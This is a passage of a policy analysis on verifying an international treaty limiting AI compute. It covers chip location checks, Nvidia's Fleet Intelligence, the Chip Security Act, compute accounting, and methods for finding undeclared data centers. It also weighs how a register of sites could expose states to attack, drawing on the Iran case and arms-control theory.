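A fast reply shows that the private key is nearby, but not necessarily that the chip is. If engineers extracted the keys from 200 chips, a small computer at Site A could answer for all of them while the chips ran elsewhere. The H100 has a private key, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. A government that hosts its own data centers could spend as long as it liked taking chips apart. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead, so there would be no stored key to steal.

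Remote tests could run daily and show which chips had stopped replying. Random visits would help check whether the other replies were genuine, because inspectors who opened the right server would find an empty slot if the chip that had supposedly been answering had been removed.

Older chips may not be able to sign anything. Scher and Thiergart estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop, and more than another year to make up a large part of the world's stock. A quicker option is to put an existing chip and a small secure processor inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years to develop this and about a year to manufacture and fit it. But technicians would have to reach each chip to install the enclosure, so the authority would need an ordinary register first. Each side would also want to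 inspect the design for weaknesses planted by the other.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

The closest product on the market is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of Nvidia's data center chips. A small program on each server sends readings such as temperature and power use to Nvidia. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the service also collects signed measurements of the chip's configuration and compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. Hopper chips, including the H100, get only the unsigned monitoring, so an inventory of Site A's original 20,000 chips would depend on the honesty of the server's owner.

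Before the launch, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers (TRT World, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave neither a starting date nor the method it would use to check locations during audits (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*).

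TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. This is a useful trial, but 100,000 chips is only about 0.5% of the world's advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million.

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into American law by having the Commerce Department require tracking of the location or inventory of exported chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the final text was not yet public.

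An earlier House Rules Committee draft of the Chip Security Act accepted several ways of checking a chip's location, including audits at the customer's site, certifications by American companies and delay-based checks. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that it can't be read as requiring a kill switch. The government would learn where a chip was, but would have to act by other means if it was in the wrong place.

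Industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether remote checks are ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports both accounts, along with CSET's finding that delay-based checks were the cheapest option. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes it hard to maintain that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that the tracking would withstand a government determined to defeat it.

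This system depends on an American company's servers and certificates, which would be a further problem for an international authority. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over what the regulator called serious security issues. These included alleged location tracking in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors. The United States would presumably be just as wary of a system in which Huawei vouched for Chinese chips. A shared register would need servers that neither side controlled and chip security that both had examined.

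### Why a correct location doesn't settle how the chips are used

Even if every check succeeds and all 20,000 H100s are at Site A, with no extra chips and no hidden room, the operator could still break the MIRI draft's limit on training. On the draft's assumptions, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, and the register would still be accurate afterwards.

To show that a site has kept to a limit, verifiers have to account for what its chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe this as compute accounting: the operator declares its jobs, verifiers confirm as many as they can, and everyone works out whether the remaining time would have been enough for a violation. In 90 days, Site A has

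20,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 43.2 million chip-hours

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 0.65% of the site's total for the quarter. To rule one out, verifiers would have to account for more than 99% of the site's chip-hours, including those when the operator says the chips were idle. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a violation would take about 28 million chip-hours, and verifiers could leave more than half the total unexplained. In either case, an operator could still evade the limit by combining unexplained hours from several sites or quarters.

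Baker and colleagues examine three technical ways to collect the evidence.

| Method | How it would work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip logs | Security features in the chip record traces of the code, data and models it handles | Proof that the supplier hasn't planted a weakness, and possibly new chips |
| Network taps | Devices between the chips copy their traffic, and verifiers look for differences from the declared job | Suitable taps, and software that can match the traffic to a job |
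| Power sensors | Meters estimate how much computing the chips did, and verifiers rerun samples of the declared jobs | Better estimates, and tests for jobs that someone has designed to deceive |

Chip logs could reveal the most, and ordinary cybersecurity products already use some of the necessary features. But a state that distrusts a chip's manufacturer has little reason to trust the chip's logs. Operators could instead add network taps and power sensors to chips they already own, and both sides could examine these devices before installation.

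Power readings alone are weak evidence. They can show that supposedly idle chips were working hard, but telling training from other heavy work is more difficult. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could do it when a state is trying to make the readings misleading. Briefly seeing the code would help verifiers learn what each kind of job normally looks like. Rerunning declared jobs is stronger evidence, but it needs a small data center that both sides trust with sensitive code and data, and building one would be a considerable project.

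Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computing could not be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. That estimate assumes governments pay for the work and install the hardware, which they have not begun to do on any large scale. Until then, an authority would have to rely on on-site inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers for evidence of how a site's computers are used.

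It could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry answers to users' questions, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cabling and network equipment without seeing any code. The method would be weaker against a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, since one group of 128 H100s could reach it alone in about three months.

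As a last resort, the operator could turn the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring inside declared facilities can be made sufficient because this option is always available, and it is far easier to confirm that a hall has no power than to confirm what a computation is for. Inspectors could seal the switches and read the meter. The owner would lose any permitted work the chips could have done, so governments would probably accept this for a few disputed halls but resist it for a whole industry.

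## Finding sites that were never declared

None of the checks at Site A would reveal a second data center that the state had left off the register. The AI data centers that companies are building openly today are so large that an authority should find them easily. The largest known site by power, an Amazon campus in Indiana, can draw 1,037 megawatts, a load that Epoch AI compares to the needs of San Diego. Size would help less in finding a site designed to be overlooked, and hardly at all in finding the small clusters that some proposals would cover.

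### MIRI's estimates by size

Scher and colleagues rate how useful various methods would be for checking on another country. The table gives their ratings for the main methods that could expose a hidden site, by the site's size in H100-equivalents. "Partly" means somewhat useful but unreliable, and a dash means they don't rate the method as useful at that size.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
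|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Partly | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very | Very | – | – | – |
| Supply-chain records | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Partly |

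These ratings are judgments. MIRI did not test them by hiding clusters of different sizes and sending people to look for them, and nobody else seems to have published such a test.

It is plausible that physical signs fade somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 chips, and that below that a searcher has to rely on paperwork and people. Some of the individual ratings are harder to accept. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which one person could run, so it isn't clear who the whistleblower would be. Scher and colleagues also rate supply-chain records at that size as very useful to foreign verifiers but only partly useful to a government searching its own territory, even though the government would have better access to them.

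### Satellite images

Epoch AI has done some of the most detailed public work on locating AI data centers from outside. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers usually start with a company announcement, a news story or an entry in another database, then look for the building in satellite images. After a newspaper report about Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

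The researchers estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimated from this a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the building implied. To estimate the site's chips from its cooling capacity, the researchers allow for heat from other equipment and then assume the site has whatever chips its owner was installing at the time.

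Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts could easily have 75 or 135. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

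The catalog has grown quickly. It launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Those sites held about 15% of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By mid-September 2026 the catalog had 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now has 96 sites, and on 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The share rose by only about two percentage points with the last ten sites, perhaps partly because the world's stock of chips was also growing.

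The other 54% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those in its catalog are in the United States. The 46% also doesn't show that Epoch AI can find concealed sites, since few of the owners were trying to hide them. A site in a rival country is a fairer test. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing power, but even this estimate drew on company disclosures as well as images.

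The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looked at two known sites in more detail. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permission for 15.

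Both cases show that analysts can use images to catch a false statement about a place they already know. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown sites, because even very large data centers can look too generic to pick out. Old images may help once the authority suspects a particular building. Those taken before the roof went on can show the foundations and sometimes where the rows of racks would stand, so the authority would benefit from an archive that went back several years before the treaty.

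Thermal images could reveal more, because a working data center always gives off heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across. But a thermal search would also turn up many other hot sites, such as foundries and bakeries. The federation leaves thermal detection of data centers to future research.

The best evidence for a minimum detectable size comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center in its test sample above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. They acknowledge that their figure for what satellites can detect depends on this one analysis. Searching a country is harder than recognizing a data center in a picture. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings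 would produce about 1,000 false leads.

### Buildings with similar power use

Koopmanschap and Barten also ask what else looks like an AI data center from outside. The table summarizes their answer.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Cooling visible outside | Ordinary places with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital campuses |
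| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-sized businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work |

A site with 10,000 H100s, the largest of these sizes, may be recognizable by its cooling towers. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A state could therefore try to hide the chips in a large building that already had cooling towers. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

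Power records offer a separate clue because data centers use electricity at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. There are hundreds of data centers above 10 megawatts, but other sites have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. An authority the size of the IAEA could plausibly visit every unexplained user of 10 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters. A 100-kilowatt cluster, however, could hide among millions of businesses in the United States alone.

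The records come from electricity companies, which a cheating state may own or be able to pressure. The site could also generate its own power. Colossus, a large data center, has run partly on gas turbines, and for Colossus 2 the company put turbines across the state line in Mississippi, as 404 Media notes. A site with its own power could be missing from the grid operator's records, although its turbines, exhaust stacks and gas pipeline might show up in satellite images.

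### Factories, mines and the seabed

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out that a state is deliberately hiding a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger one to be difficult to conceal. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine the seabed as a possible hiding place. Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft ran a 240-kilowatt one off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones off Hainan.

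The study assumes a far bigger installation of 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts, in 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 megawatts each. The pods would cover between 1.7 and 9 hectares of seabed at a depth of about 35 meters. No fully submerged pod with independently verified figures has reached 2 megawatts.

Such a cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. The study estimates how much it would warm the water:

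temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of a cubic meter of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of water that mixes)

An underwater cluster 100 meters wide that releases 200 megawatts of heat would warm the water by only 0.3°C, which is within natural variation, if the current were 0.17 meters a second and the heat mixed through a depth of 10 meters. Coastal currents are usually faster. In a still lake the rise could be 0.7°C to 2.4°C, so a state hiding a cluster would have to avoid the calm waters where building would be easiest. Microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 km, which usually means entering the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same pitch.

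Construction would be much easier to notice, because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that the cluster would need. Maintenance would be a recurring problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs require someone to unplug, clean or replace a part.

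Teague and colleagues conclude that only a wealthy state that cared more about concealment than cost would try this, and that it would have better options on land. Technicians can work normally in a mine, and an ordinary industrial building is even more convenient because deliveries and staff attract no attention. They compare these options only briefly, without analyzing underground sites in the same detail, and concede that sites on land may be easier to detect after construction. Their conclusion still seems right, since a mine solves the maintenance problem and may already have roads, power and a reason for trucks to come and go.

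A site hidden in a mine would still have to release 150 megawatts of heat, through vents or into water. Ground sensors might pick up vibrations from its pumps and fans, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that somebody has to place them near the suspected site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

### Chip accounting

Smaller buildings are harder to find, so another approach is to estimate how many chips a country should have and compare that with the number it has declared. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chip manufacturers, server makers and distributors. They argue that even a classified government program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. International inspectors could check a sample of the sales records.

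For the world as a whole, the chips ever made, minus losses and certified destruction, should equal the chips declared. For one country, the authority must also count trade:

chips that should be declared = chips made + imports − exports − losses − certified destruction

The figures below are for an invented country.

| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made in the country | 3,000,000 |
| Imported | + 8,200,000 |
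| Exported | − 900,000 |
| Recorded losses | − 100,000 |
| Certified destruction | − 200,000 |
| Should be declared | 10,000,000 |
| Declared | 9,850,000 |
| Unexplained | 150,000 |

If the calculated total could be wrong by 2%, the margin is 200,000 H100-equivalents in either direction, so the gap of 150,000 may only reflect poor records. More worryingly, a state could hide 200,000 and show no gap if the errors happened to cancel them out. On MIRI's assumptions, that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 84 minutes and 10^26 in six days. The authority would need a total accurate to 0.01% to bring the margin down to 1,000.

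Serial numbers can achieve that for new chips, so most of the error would come from chips that companies sold before anyone was tracking them. Recorded losses are the easiest item to abuse, since a state could report that a warehouse fire destroyed 50,000 chips it had moved. The authority should ask to see the remains, as with broken chips.

Current estimates of the world's stock of AI chips are not nearly accurate enough to reveal undeclared sites. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to put the stock above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later figure of 20.2 million, but it counts chips of all speeds, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth.

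Estimates for China differ much more. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites a Chinese industry conference figure of 788 exaFLOPS (788 × 10^18 operations a second) in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The market research firm IDC expected the total to reach the equivalent of 1.05 million H100s by the end of the year. But Tao also cites an Epoch AI estimate that China had about 15% of the world's AI computing, and 15% of the January stock would be at least 2.25 million H100-equivalents. The two approaches differ by a factor of two, though they may not count the same machines. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate.

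The amount of smuggling is even less certain. Scher and colleagues cite no source for their range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s smuggled into China. The Institute for Progress forecast that smuggled chips would supply 7% of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. If China's stock were still 2.25 million then, 7% would be about 160,000, near the bottom of Scher and colleagues' range, but the stock will probably be larger. The range spans 900,000 chips, more than four times the margin in the invented example.

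Sales records also show who owns the chips but not where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the traced chips are where their owners say they are. A government could take chips from a well-known company and move them to a secret site without changing the sales records.

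### People who might know

A secret data center needs electricians, cooling technicians, equipment suppliers and guards as well as AI researchers. Any of them might talk, as defectors from Iraq did. How much an authority can expect from this depends on how many people know. Suppose each person has a 0.2% chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

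1 − 0.998^(number of people who know)

The chance that at least one person speaks out would then be 63% for 500 people, 10% for 50 and 1% for 5. The real chances could be far lower, because a state would choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little. Scher and colleagues expect people to be more willing to speak if fear of AI is widespread, and they think governments would sign their treaty only if it were.

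To make speaking up safer, the draft would have governments offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and help leaving the country. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives informants no such protection. The draft doesn't include cash rewards, because a government might see them as payments to its citizens for betraying their country.

Inspectors could use interviews to get information from people who would never volunteer it. They could ask a technician at a declared site where else she has installed the same equipment, and compare her answer with the supplier's delivery records. Repair shops are also worth visiting, because the owner of a hidden cluster can't send its broken chips to a declared depot. But foreign inspectors would probably be allowed only a limited number of interviews, and a state could coach the people it made available.

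Intelligence agencies can collect information without the host's permission. Intercepted communications may reveal less than expected, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator could completely disconnect the training network from the outside world. Agencies may still have methods that the public literature doesn't describe, so estimates from open sources could be too pessimistic. Scher and colleagues want governments to start looking before a treaty takes effect. Before then, most owners have little reason to hide chips, though some may already be doing so.

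### Challenge inspections

All these methods produce suspicions that someone must then check in person. A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a suspected site, whether or not the state has declared it. Under the MIRI draft, the state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in once the agreement's governing council had approved an inspection. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

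Twenty-four hours' notice is short enough for inspecting a large site. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, and even if the state removed them in time, inspectors would find an empty hall with 12 megawatts of power and cooling, which the state would have to explain. But the state could move two servers holding 16 chips in a van before the inspectors arrived.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which is too few for a random search, so their success depends on the information used to choose the sites. If 400 buildings looked suspicious and one of them held the hidden cluster, 20 random visits would have a 5% chance of finding it. If analysts could narrow the list to 40, the chance would rise to 50%.

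### What a failed search proves

Suppose the authority uses every method it has and finds nothing. What that proves depends on how likely a hidden site seemed beforehand and how likely the search was to find one. If the search never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance of a hidden site is:

prior × chance of missing it ÷ (prior × chance of missing it + 1 − prior)

The prior is the estimated chance, before the search, that a country has a hidden site. Imagine that 100 of 1,000 countries have one, so the prior is 10%. A search with an 80% chance of detecting a site would expose 80 of the 100 and miss 20. It would also find nothing in the 900 countries without one, so the chance that a country has a hidden site after a search finds nothing is 20 ÷ 920, or about 2.2%. If 300 of the 1,000 had a hidden site, the search would miss 60, and the remaining chance would be 60 ÷ 760, or about 7.9%.

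| Chance of detecting a hidden site | Remaining chance, 10% prior | Remaining chance, 30% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 25.5% |

If a search would probably have found a hidden site, finding nothing is real evidence that there isn't one. If the search had only a 20% chance of success, which may be optimistic for a cluster of 100 chips, finding nothing barely changes the likelihood that a site exists. Two governments can also reasonably draw different conclusions from the same failed search if one was more suspicious beforehand. The 20% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the detection rate for concealed data centers.

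Adding more methods helps less than one might expect if they tend to fail at the same sites. Three methods that each detect half of all hidden sites would together detect 87.5% if their failures were unrelated:

1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875

Suppose half the hidden sites are carelessly hidden, and each method has a 90% chance of detecting them. The other half are well hidden, perhaps in mines with their own generators, and each method has only a 10% chance. Each method still detects half of all hidden sites on average. But all three methods miss a well-hidden site 72.9% of the time and a carelessly hidden one 0.1% of the time, so together they detect only 63.5% of hidden sites and miss 36.5%. If the prior probability that a hidden site exists is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 3.9%, instead of the 1.4% that the simpler calculation gives. Nearly all the sites that escape detection are the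 well-hidden ones, which probably belong to the states with the most to hide.

An authority should therefore choose methods that fail for different reasons. Satellite images, aerial photographs and thermal images can all miss a site hidden in a mine. Sales records might still show that 20,000 chips are missing, and an electrician who worked at the site might say where they went.

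## What disclosure gives away, and how to limit it

A state with no hidden sites may still have good reasons to resist a register. The entries that let an authority check compliance could also show a rival where to aim its missiles, how much computing the state has, and which of its agencies use it. The table compares what a well-informed rival can probably already learn with what a detailed register and its inspections would add.

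| Information | What a rival can probably learn already | What a register and inspections would add |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Those of many large commercial sites | Small, disguised and military sites |
| National computing capacity | Rough estimates | A nearly exact total |
| Military use | Hints from ownership, guards and budgets | Confirmation that a particular base has AI chips |
| Customers | Large contracts that companies announce | Government agencies and foreign firms that rent chips |
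| Pace of development | Model releases and new buildings | Chip deliveries and planned training runs, weeks ahead |
| Weak points | Substations and cooling equipment outdoors | Which hall holds the newest chips, and how the network joins them |

Declaring the coordinates of the biggest commercial sites gives away almost nothing, because many are already in Epoch AI's public catalog. The national total may be more sensitive, especially for a country that is behind. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that international inspections might expose stocks of war material that had fallen to "a dangerously low level". *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the Admiralty's view that Britain could accept such low stocks only while other countries didn't know about them. A government with half as many AI chips as its rivals believe would have a similar reason not to disclose its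 total.

### The register as a target list

The most serious objection to a register is a short argument:

1. Precise information about sites helps an attacker or a saboteur.
2. States expect that a rival may attack or sabotage them.
3. They will therefore refuse to declare their sites, or leave out the ones they most want to protect.

Disclosure has already been an obstacle in nuclear diplomacy. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons at the start of talks. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) explains that North Korea did not want to hand over a target list that could enable a preventive attack. The United States would still have had the list if the talks had collapsed.

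An attacker would gain more from a complete list than from better coordinates for sites it already knows. Suppose a state has 2 million H100-equivalents spread evenly over 50 sites, and its rival knows where 40 of them are. If the rival destroyed all 40, the state would still have 400,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days under the MIRI draft's assumptions. The attack would probably not be worth the risk. With a complete register, the rival could hope to destroy all 50. The treaty needs a complete register for verification, so this danger grows as the register improves.

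The case of the Stuxnet computer worm suggests that a description of a data center's network or cooling controls could be more useful to a saboteur than the center's address. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010, was written for the particular control equipment there. There is no public evidence that its makers got those details from Iran's declarations.

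How much a state fears attack depends on who its rivals are. The United States and China can each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so neither is likely to bomb the other's data centers lightly, though either might try deniable sabotage. Smaller countries have less protection. The MIRI draft would require them to declare their chips and would also permit force, as a last resort, against a project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. A small state could comply for ten years, withdraw after a dispute and find that the most powerful members still had a record of where its computing sites were.

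### The attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and later that month the United States bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. IAEA inspectors had visited the sites almost daily for years, according to The National's *IAEA vote urges Iran to come clean about nuclear programme* (2025). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said "a line was crossed".

The attacks are weak evidence that declarations help an attacker find targets. Iran's rivals already knew about Natanz and Fordow when Iran declared them. The IAEA did publish how many centrifuges each plant had and where Iran was making its most highly enriched uranium. That may have helped the attackers choose what to hit first, but they also had their own intelligence.

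The case is much stronger evidence that states will expect attacks. Iran had declared the main plants and admitted inspectors, and neither step protected them. Iran International's *Iran warns of immediate response to any US attack* reports that in June 2026 Iran's atomic energy organization told the IAEA's board that no country had been under as much monitoring or suffered as many attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. Other governments can conclude that declaration and inspection don't prevent attacks, even if they don't accept Iran's account of its program.

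Iran then refused access. In December 2025 the head of its atomic energy organization said that inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the IAEA had written rules for what happens after an attack on a registered facility (Tawfeeq, 2025, *Iran refuses inspection of nuclear sites until IAEA provides new guidelines*). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again. Iran let inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant that September but kept them out of the key sites (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the Iranian mission wrote that normal safeguards "cannot and will not resume under abnormal circumstances" (Tabnak, *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*).

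The attacks don't explain all of this, because Iran had begun restricting monitoring several years earlier. But the objection closely fits the case of a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the Israeli attack began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. If Iran's enemies don't know either, Iran has a strong reason not to complete the declaration.

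TRT World's *IAEA* reports that Iranian officials also blame the agency for providing a justification for the bombing. The day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board had declared Iran in violation of its obligations. An AI authority could likewise put a state in danger by announcing that its declaration was false, even if the authority kept every address secret.

The attackers also lost information about Iran's nuclear material. Before the first war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency could not verify the material's state or rule out its diversion, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Even basic facts became hard to establish. Reuters' *IAEA Disputes Iran Claim Nuclear Site Was Struck*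 (2026) reports that in March Grossi told his board he had no indication of damage to nuclear installations in the new war, and that moments later Iran's ambassador said attackers had struck Natanz the day before. After an attack on declared data centers, a state could similarly remove the surviving chips and bar inspectors from looking for them.

### Why secrecy can also invite an attack

A defender of the register can reply that hiding a site is also dangerous. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, although Iraq had declared it and the IAEA was inspecting it. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor.

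Iraq's later history is a stronger example. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programs, but it kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself rather than hidden weapons. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Inspecting his palaces would have revealed his security arrangements there, and the office responsible for concealing weapons also ran his bodyguard. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

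Declaring its sites makes a state safer only if it reduces the chance of attack enough to outweigh the extra damage a rival could do with a complete list. Suppose a rival with the list would destroy all of a state's AI computing, while a rival without it would destroy 70%. If declaring reduces the yearly chance of attack from 5% to 2%, the expected yearly loss falls from 3.5% of the computing to 2%. If declaring reduces the chance only to 4%, the expected loss rises to 4%, and the state would be safer not declaring.

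The reply is convincing for large commercial data centers, because rivals can already see them and hiding them would mostly create suspicion. It is less convincing for a few thousand unnoticed chips on a military base. It also does little to reassure a state whose enemy seems likely to attack any site the state declares, which is how Iran describes its position.

### Transparency against security

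Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation of why states so rarely agree to limit arms. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the other side would rather use the information in an attack or an arms race than keep the agreement (the security requirement). If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

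Their model covers one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount the model applies to later periods, the monitored state has no reason to cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves both sides by avoiding conflict, so it is also the largest reward the monitoring state can offer. G is what the cheater gains if it succeeds, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, because the monitoring state will learn about a success even if it missed the preparations.

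Take λ = 0.1, S = 20 and k = 1. If success is worth 50, monitoring must have at least an 11% chance of detecting the effort in each period. If success is worth 100, the minimum is 39%. Suppose that monitoring with more than a 25% chance of detection would expose too much for the monitored state to be safe. The two states can then make an agreement if success is worth 50, but not if it is worth 100. Expectations about AI can therefore determine whether an agreement is possible, since a government that thinks a short lead in AI would be decisive will demand intrusive checks.

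The conflict is mild when the other side can count the weapons from outside. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. They made no similar agreement on aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production. AI training clusters fall between the two. They are large and take time to build, but the same cluster can be used to run a shopping website or plan a military operation.

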